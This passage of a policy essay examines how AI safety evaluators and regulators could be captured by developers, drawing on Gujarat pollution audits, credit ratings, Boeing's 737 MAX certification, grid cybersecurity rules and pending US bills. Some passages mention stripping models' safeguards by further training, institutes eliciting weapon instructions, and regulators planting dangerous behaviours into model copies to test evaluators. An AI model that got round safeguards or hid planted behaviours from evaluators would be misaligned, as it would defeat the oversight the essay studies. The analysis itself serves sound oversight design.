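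*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors charged less than it cost to take the measurements, so they presumably did not take them all.

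The researchers and the board tried out a different system on the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant;
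- staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

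Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction.

The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations. Honest audits changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from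 an honest report, because the board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much each one contributed. They doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no repeat checks could keep the extra money, and with repeat checks but no random assignment, plants would still look for a lenient auditor. One clue is that audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Another is that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though the researchers had no randomised comparison for the bonus.

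The board introduced random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. Duflo and colleagues had measured the effect for only two years and warned that it might weaken later, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

A government could apply the central pool and random assignment to AI audits fairly directly. The repeat checks are harder to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests a false report. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because they asked it different questions or one tried harder to get past its safeguards.

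Deterring false reports takes a larger penalty when specialists dispute the test. Suppose a false report brings an evaluator $100,000 of future business and a regulator rechecks 20% of reports. If rechecks expose every false report they examine, the penalty must exceed $500,000 (0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000). If specialists dispute the test so much that rechecks expose only half of those false reports, the penalty must exceed $1 million. Some honest evaluators would probably have to pay it too.

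AI tests are easier to repeat than emissions readings because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second evaluator can run the same test on it months later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so even an honest repeat reading measures something slightly different.

### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more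 to gain from a good rating.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers began to predict defaults better and earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. The proposed reason is that a contract with the issuer improves the flow of private information to the agency. AI developers could make a similar argument for choosing their own evaluators, since they may share more with people they trust. But corporate bonds in the 1970s were fairly simple, and it soon became clear from defaults which ratings had been right.

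Ratings did much more damage when the products became complicated. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and pays investors in a fixed order. The investors who are paid first hold the safest slice, which gets the top rating of AAA, and banks wanted this slice to be as large as possible. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, using data from one large agency. In 84% of cases, the agency allowed a larger AAA slice than its own model implied, and the average addition was 12.1% of the whole CDO. CDOs with larger additions were downgraded more later, which suggests that the analysts were not correcting the model with better judgement.

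Agencies also had access to more cautious opinions. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments with different financial incentives at one agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored them afterwards.

Inflated ratings have two common explanations, which call for different remedies. In "rating shopping", every agency is honest but the bank uses only the most favourable opinions. Requiring banks to disclose every rating they request would largely solve this. In "rating catering", an agency relaxes its standards to keep the bank's business, so the ratings would be inflated even if the bank disclosed all of them.

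Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that rating agencies catering to banks fits the evidence on CDOs better than banks shopping for ratings. If banks had only been shopping, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P should have been safer than those with one rating, but they defaulted more often. In a comparison of the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs, when Moody's assumptions allowed a 10% larger AAA slice, S&P approved a slice about 7% larger than its own model allowed. Moody's adjusted by 3.5% when S&P was more lenient. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, testified that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Two AI evaluators that both depended on a developer for work could give a regulator the same false reassurance.

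The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crash for the US government, concluded that major firms and investors had relied blindly on credit ratings. Some financial rules also used ratings to limit what investors could buy, so a bank that obtained an inflated rating weakened those rules without lobbying any official. A law that accepts an AI auditor's certificate as proof of safety could be weakened in the same way.

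Concern for their reputation should in theory have restrained the agencies. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied S&P after it made a procedural mistake and lost much of its business in rating commercial mortgage securities. S&P then eased its standards compared with other agencies and recovered part of the market, apparently because issuers were willing to overlook the mistake in return for generous ratings.

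Penalties after the crash did not stop the problem either. Moody's and S&P reached large settlements with the US government and renewed their promises about quality. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls, and measured how much a downgrade would cost each borrower. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was 26% less likely. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, and the researchers found no sign that it weakened after the settlements.

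Random assignment would have addressed the cause more directly. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* explains that Congress told the SEC to study a system in which a public body or self-regulatory organisation would choose the rating agency for each complex product. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report described this option and two others, and recommended a roundtable to discuss them. More than a decade later, three of the ten registered agencies still earned 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

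Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects licensed AI verifiers to behave as the rating agencies did. A strict verifier would lose clients at once, while a lenient one might not be punished for a decade. He adds that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. The Gujarat case partly addresses this second point, because auditors there competed for a bonus by being accurate instead of competing for clients by being cheap or lenient, but such a bonus only works if someone can measure accuracy.

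The comparison fits some AI evaluators better than others. METR takes no fees from developers, whereas the signatories of the White House Accord will hire their own auditors. Those auditors may also depend on each client more than a rating agency does. An auditor with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if it offended one and that client left.

Griffin and Tang could detect inflated ratings because they could compare the agency's decisions with its own model. AI evaluators could leave similar evidence by publishing their tests and pass marks before they see an AI model. Anyone could then notice if an evaluator had lowered the pass mark for a particular client.

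### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. An engineer in Boeing's delegated unit acts on behalf of the FAA, but Boeing pays her salary and decides whether to promote her.

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. NBC Bay Area reports that the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. Investigators found that a flight-control program called MCAS contributed to both crashes. It could automatically push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

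*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Official investigations identified at least three ways information went missing.

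In a 2012 Boeing simulator session, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The US House transportation committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about the test.

In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The inspector general's first report, in 2020, found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

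In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training airline pilots need. As a result, manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS.

Only Boeing's deception comes close to capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. It was deliberate, changed an official decision, and favoured Boeing, which wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. The failure to share information between two FAA offices did not require any influence from Boeing. Making the delegates more independent would not have fixed that failure, because the agency already had the information.

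The 737 MAX case is weaker evidence about delegation in general than the Gujarat case is about paid auditors. Investigators studied the 737 MAX because it failed, and there is no comparison with aircraft that only government staff checked. The DOT Office of Inspector General worried about undue pressure on Boeing's delegates and doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably spot the next serious problem. But the office's 14 recommendations aimed to improve certification and the supervision of Boeing's unit. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021) notes that a bipartisan law followed the committee's own investigation.

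The inspector general also found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing aircraft model. The AI laws in California and New York have a similar gap, because developers decide which changes to an AI model need a new disclosure.

METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's delegates, because they work for METR and can publish their findings. The internal teams required by the White House Accord are more like Boeing's delegates, because they are the developers' own employees. They also lack the kind of regulator that Boeing's delegates had, with its own test pilots, experienced engineers and legal power to keep the product off the market.

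### Cybersecurity rules for the electricity grid

Companies helped write the cybersecurity rules for the American electricity grid, and the rules became stricter over time. A 2005 law, passed after a huge blackout, made grid reliability standards mandatory. A private organisation, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts them with the industry. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to cover a new subject, but it cannot write standards itself.

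The first mandatory cybersecurity standards, which FERC approved in 2008, let power companies decide which of their assets were critical. Companies had a reason to list as few as possible, because the rules applied only to equipment connected with those assets. In a NERC survey the following year, only 31% of the companies that replied had identified at least one critical asset. NERC's head of security wrote to the industry to question the result. Later versions replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the generating capacity of a power plant, and extended some protection to less important systems. FERC had also told NERC to delete wording that let companies apply the rules according to their "reasonable business judgment".

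Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg's *Beyond regulatory capture* (2018) draws on the grid standards to argue that the idea of capture has limited scholars' understanding of expertise. The knowledge needed to control public risks often exists only inside the industry, so a regulator that avoided companies would remain ignorant. The paper describes an alternative, "coproduction", in which regulators and companies develop expertise together. This fits cybersecurity on the grid well, because neither regulators nor companies had all the knowledge at the start. Few people had both a utility engineer's knowledge of how to keep the power on and a security specialist's knowledge of how attackers break into computers. Mandatory rules gave companies a reason to train people in both, and inspections let officials learn from those people.

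The history is good evidence that rules drafted by industry do not have to be weak. The first version gave companies wide discretion, and the industry's own standards body later helped remove much of it. But a case history cannot show that the grid is now safer than it would have been under rules written by FERC alone. The broader version of the standards also came about a decade after the 2005 law, and an AI standard would have become obsolete many times in that period.

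Grid security resembles frontier AI more closely than pollution or bonds do in that serious attacks are rare, so neither companies nor regulators can judge a safeguard by counting disasters. But utilities have different incentives from AI developers. Many have a local monopoly and can recover compliance costs through regulated prices, so a stricter rule costs them little and sharing a warning does not help a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their planned Standards Authority would have no supervisor like FERC.

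### Few evaluators, few developers and rare failures

These industries differ from AI, and from one another, in how easily anyone can find out that a checker was wrong.

| | Who pays the checkers | How others can test their work | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | Repeat the measurement | Within days, if someone repeats it |
| Credit ratings | Usually the issuer | Compare ratings with later defaults | Often after years |
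| Boeing's delegated unit | The manufacturer | Inspect documents, test the aircraft | Sometimes only after a crash |
| Grid cybersecurity | Power companies, through fees | Inspect the safeguards | Perhaps only after an attack |
| Frontier AI | Developers, donors or governments | Rerun tests whose meaning specialists dispute | Unknown |

Random assignment also works less well in a small field. Eighteen audit firms worked under the new rules in Gujarat in the first year. If each were equally likely to be assigned a given factory each year, the same firm would audit that factory about once in 18 years. With four qualified AI evaluators, each would evaluate a given developer about once in four years. Both sides would know this, so the evaluator would still have a reason to avoid offending the developer.

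Changing evaluators every year would also waste a lot of effort, because each one needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. A government could appoint an AI evaluator for three years and forbid the developer to dismiss it, which would protect the evaluator's independence without requiring a new one to learn the systems every year. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reputation to lose, but add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

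It would be hard to test any of these reforms on AI developers as rigorously as Duflo and colleagues tested theirs. If five developers switched to randomly assigned evaluators and the true rate of false reports stayed at 29%, as it was in Gujarat under the old rules, there would still be an 18% chance of finding no false reports among the five (0.71⁵). A government could then easily conclude that the reform had worked when it hadn't.

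Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. This may suit AI better than factories. An AI regulator could train a dangerous behaviour into copies of a model, mix them with ordinary copies, and ask several evaluators to examine them all. If one evaluator found the behaviour in eight of ten altered models and another in three, the regulator would learn something about their skill without waiting for a disaster. Evaluators would have to believe that each model came from a paying client, or the exercise would test only their competence, not their willingness to report bad news. Planted behaviours might also be easier to find than real ones. The regulator would also need engineers to build the altered models, or would have to ask a developer to build them.

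## Expertise inside government

A regulator would need its own engineers to plant dangerous behaviour in test models, or even to repeat an evaluator's work, and most governments employ very few. Engineers can be useful even if they run no tests, because a lobbyist or consultant takes a greater risk by exaggerating to an official who knows how to check the claim.

### What in-house experts add

Meta tested its Llama 3 model by measuring how often it complied with requests for harmful content. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) points out that the test did not measure how cheaply users can get round the safeguards by training the model a little further. An official who saw only Meta's score might conclude that the model was safe to release, whereas an engineer would ask for a second score, taken after someone had removed the safeguards.

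Crawford and Sobel's model shows how much even a crude check can be worth. In the earlier example, the right limit could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a regulator that took advice from a company with a bias of 0.1 had an expected loss of 0.031. Suppose the agency's staff can now run one test, which reliably shows whether the right limit is above or below 0.5. The agency can set 0.25 or 0.75 without asking the company anything, and its loss is

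0.5²/12 ≈ 0.021

The company's advice can still improve on this. If the test points to the lower half, the company can credibly say whether the right limit is below 0.05, because at that point its ideal of 0.15 lies halfway between the two limits the agency would set (0.025 and 0.275). The same holds at 0.55 in the upper half. With both the test and the advice, the loss is

2 × (0.05³ + 0.45³)/12 ≈ 0.015

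or about half of what it was with advice alone. If the company's bias is 0.3, its direct advice is worthless, and the test reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.021. The agency's own skill therefore adds most where the industry's advice is least reliable.

The UK's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. An agency that can afford 10 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while a criminal who pays for 1,000 is almost certain to get in. If the agency's attempts all fail, the developer could cite that result as evidence that the model is safe.

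### Three government offices

The British, American and European offices that deal with frontier models differ greatly in funding and legal power, and the best-funded tester has no power to compel anyone.

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's number | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
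| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| By agreement | Access to models before release | Access to models before release | Commitments under the Code of Practice |
| By compulsion | Nothing | Nothing | Information, evaluations, safety measures, withdrawal from the market, fines |

Britain's AI Security Institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In 2025 it advertised senior technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading developer pays. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, and got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. In October 2026 the government promised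 the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

**The United States.** CAISI examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman*. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at slightly more than a sixth, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another federal fund.

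CAISI's greater weakness is that nobody has to act on its findings. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days earlier, but that a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders decided the outcome. That same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The safety documents for OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

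Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that a White House office had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please technology companies, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more attention and money. If officials suppressed a finding at a company's request and a dangerous model reached the public as a result, that would be a clear case of capture that technical skill inside CAISI could not have prevented.

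**The European Union.** The AI Office has powers that the other two lack. According to Paskov and colleagues, it can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, ask for safety measures, have a model taken off the market and, in extreme cases, impose fines. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Using independent experts could bring back the conflicts of interest that arose with the consultants on the Code of Practice. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing group of vetted researchers to keep the EU's testing methods sound and up to date. This would at least let the office judge the experts' work by a common standard.

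Some of the companies whose models these offices test want the offices to have more money. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. In Britain, the industry association techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the government announced it, according to its *Budget Bytes*. The companies may value competent testing, or they may rather have a well-funded tester that cannot block a release than a regulator that can.

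The same British budget included a biosecurity programme to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access. If the programme's scientists come to rely on the credits, as METR does on free computing, ministers will have one more reason to avoid a quarrel with the two companies.

### How experts reach government

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. He hoped to recruit them for "tours of duty", FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). A government that wants people with recent experience of frontier models will mostly have to hire them from developers.

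AISI has openly recruited from AI laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, comes from the same small group of laboratories. Such people know which tests developers run and which they skip. They may also share their former colleagues' assumptions, and some may own shares. If an official held $5 million of stock in a developer and a strict rule would reduce its value by 4%, the rule would cost her $200,000, perhaps more than her annual salary. Selling the shares would remove this financial interest, but she might still have friends at the developer and share their assumptions.

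Paul Christiano's career shows how closely the roles can overlap. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, and in July 2026 Transformer described him as CAISI's head of AI safety. He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and was reportedly a candidate to advise the planned Standards Authority. These organisations all want him because few people know the field better. But an official who consulted CAISI, OpenAI and the Standards Authority could be getting partly the same person's views from all three.

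A government can also be too strict about where its experts have worked. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as CAISI's director in April 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. His successor, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. An agency that excludes everyone from one developer while employing people from its competitors can end up with experts who are all biased in the same direction, which Krishna and Morgan's model suggests is the least useful combination.

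**Secondments.** A secondment is a temporary posting, often with a right to return to the old employer. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel notes that Britain brings private-sector specialists into its departments, Singapore also sends civil servants to companies, and Canada plans to place 50 outside leaders in its public service. A secondee has more recent knowledge than a permanent official, but also a stronger conflict of interest. An engineer who spends six months designing a government's cyber tests and then returns to a developer knows exactly what the tests miss. Von Knebel recommends that each secondment include a plan for teaching permanent staff, since otherwise the agency will need another secondee when the first one leaves.

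In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics thought the fellows would steer Congress towards focusing on catastrophic risks and adopting licensing rules that would suit the leading developers. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, and Horizon denied promoting any particular policy.

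Privately funded congressional fellowships are a strong version of the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, because the free labour works inside the legislator's own office. The office gets a technically trained adviser it could not otherwise afford, and the funder influences which subjects have advisers. This matters even if the funder gives the fellows no instructions. If a foundation pays for ten fellows on catastrophic risk and nobody pays for one on workplace surveillance, Congress will probably do more about catastrophic risk.

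Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz has put his Anthropic shares into his foundation. Politicians now have more obvious reasons to worry about the most advanced models, above all the Hugging Face break-in, so it is harder to attribute a safety bill to a fellow's influence. Coefficient Giving's money still reaches the debate in other ways. For example, it is the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this and argues for a stronger CAISI.

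**Think tanks and expert groups.** Advice from a think tank is usually public, and outsiders can check it without a developer's data. Paskov and her three co-authors wrote their proposal for the EU while three of them worked at RAND. "Gifts from RAND supporters" funded the work, and the paper does not name the supporters. The four also belong to the kind of research community that would staff the group they propose. An official might want to know these facts, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

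An official expert group can be worse if its membership is lopsided. Von Knebel cites the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote widely praised ethics guidelines before the AI Act but had only four ethicists among its 52 members. The group dropped proposed absolute "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens to produce what industry representatives called a "positive vision".

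### Officials who hope for industry jobs

An official who wants a job in the industry may go easy on it, as critics usually assume, but may also be tough on it, since a company may prefer to hire someone who has shown great skill against it.

Research has found both effects. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers who brought civil cases for the American securities regulator. On average, the prospect of a job at a private law firm was associated with more aggressive enforcement. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the reverse among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the patents they granted were of lower quality. Von Knebel reports that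 commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of the industry in their last year in office.

The difference may be what a future employer can see. A government lawyer shows her ability by winning hard cases in open court, so going easy on a defendant would hide it. A patent examiner makes many routine decisions that few outsiders study, but a firm that benefits from a generous one knows which examiner made it.

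Work at an AI institute includes both kinds of task. Publishing a new way past a model's safeguards shows off a skill that every developer wants to hire for. A researcher who decides in private whether an ambiguous result is serious enough to report can do a developer a favour unnoticed. If this explanation is right, CAISI's silence since June is harmful because it has removed the public credit for finding faults and made leniency harder to detect. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on AI officials, and there are too few of them for a reliable statistical study.

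### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use and before release, so the draft would cover internally used models, which current disclosure laws mostly miss. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow.

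This removes the private intermediary. The evaluators would work for the public, and the developer could neither choose nor dismiss them. But the government would have to recruit and pay them. METR has six people at Anthropic. If the government put six in each of the five companies whose models CAISI now examines, and each evaluator cost $350,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the total would be $10.5 million, more than Congress gave CAISI for all its work in 2026. Embedded officials would also be as likely as METR's staff to befriend the developer's employees, and some would hope to work there. Rotating them between companies would help, though some knowledge would be lost. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. That is a long delay in this field, though CAISI would need much of it to recruit.

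Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the evaluations. His September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), had called for truly independent monitors inside AI companies. Today a developer can release a model without having run a particular test. Under an approval rule, missing evidence would hurt the developer, because a licensing agency could refuse approval until it saw the result.

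Licensing only helps if the agency can judge what it is approving. In the yes-or-no model of advice, a regulator with no evidence of its own does best to approve everything a moderately biased developer recommends, so its licence adds little. Licensing is also open to an old form of capture, in which established companies use it to keep out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board used its licences to keep new airlines out for decades, and established AI developers could press for requirements that newer rivals cannot meet. Politicians could also use licensing to reward or punish particular companies.

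The FRONTIER Act relies most on private assessors. The version that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July would create an under secretary to license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

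Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a column critical of the bill, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors would delay new companies as effectively as a ban. It acknowledges that the July text required such assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The text also addressed assessors' conflicts of interest and required Congress's audit office to study the assessor market every year. That study is a useful safeguard because, if two assessors had most of the clients, it could reveal this before either became too important to lose its licence.

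The July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that threshold. A 2025 Senate bill used the same number and let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but only Congress could approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring Congress's approval would stop an agency from quietly exempting a favoured company, but it would also leave an outdated threshold in place until Congress changed it.

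The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Ending debate on a bill normally takes 60 votes, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

Congress keeps proposing new work for CAISI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have it track the extent to which AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The House science committee has approved $20 million a year for the centre, but Obernolte thinks it will need about $100 million. An agency with too few staff for its duties has to rely more on the companies for information, so a law that adds duties without money can widen the information gap.

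### Remedies and their own risks

These proposals repair different links between developer, expert and official, and each one opens a new route for influence.

| Remedy | Link it repairs | Main cost | Its own capture risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Developer to agency | Staff to read and check reports | Companies choose the emphasis, or send too much |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Developer to agency | Scarce, expensive specialists | Friendships and hopes of a job |
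| Approval before release | Evidence to decision | Delay, and staff to judge applications | Rules that keep newcomers out |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Expert to agency | Fewer eligible experts | Selective enforcement |
| Cooling-off periods | Official to future employer | Harder recruitment | Exemptions for favoured people |
| Funded public advocates | Public to agency | Grants | Government picks agreeable critics |

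Mandatory reporting is the most advanced of these in American law. The lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States* that California and New York have reporting duties, and that Illinois will add yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. For the reports to be useful, the government has to pay people to read them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

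Von Knebel recommends a cooling-off period of at least two years before a regulator may join a company she oversaw, but acknowledges that such bans can deter good candidates. Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year at a developer and $200,000 at an agency. Two years at the agency would cost her $1.6 million in lost pay. If she then had to spend the cooling-off period at a university on the same $200,000 salary, the total would be $3.2 million. The field has so few employers that, if an agency tested every leading model, the ban would keep its former staff out of most of the jobs they are trained for. A narrower rule could forbid former officials to lobby their old agency or work on models they had tested, but still let them return to research.

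Higher public salaries would reduce the problem at its source, and von Knebel suggests setting them by comparison with private-sector jobs. Funding them through fees from developers would spare the agency a yearly argument over its budget, but von Knebel notes that the American drug regulator's reliance on company fees has coincided with faster approvals and more safety withdrawals afterwards. This is only a correlation, and faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner, but it is still a reason for Congress to set the fees by law rather than let companies bargain over them.

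Von Knebel points to Canada's energy regulator, which supports the public's side of the argument by paying nonprofit groups and individuals to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. The EU's grants to consumer and union representatives on standards committees serve a similar purpose. An AI agency could do the same, ideally with an independent panel choosing the recipients so that officials could not fund only the critics they find convenient. The agency would also have to share some of its own test results with advocacy groups, under a duty of confidence if necessary, because funding alone would not let them test unreleased models.

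A cheaper option is for agencies to publish a table with each final rule that lists the comments they received and explains why they accepted or rejected them. Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators do this. If the chairs of Europe's Code of Practice had done the same, readers would know their stated reasons for moving discrimination to the list of optional risks. An agency under industry influence could still write plausible excuses, but experts inside and outside the agency would have specific claims to check.
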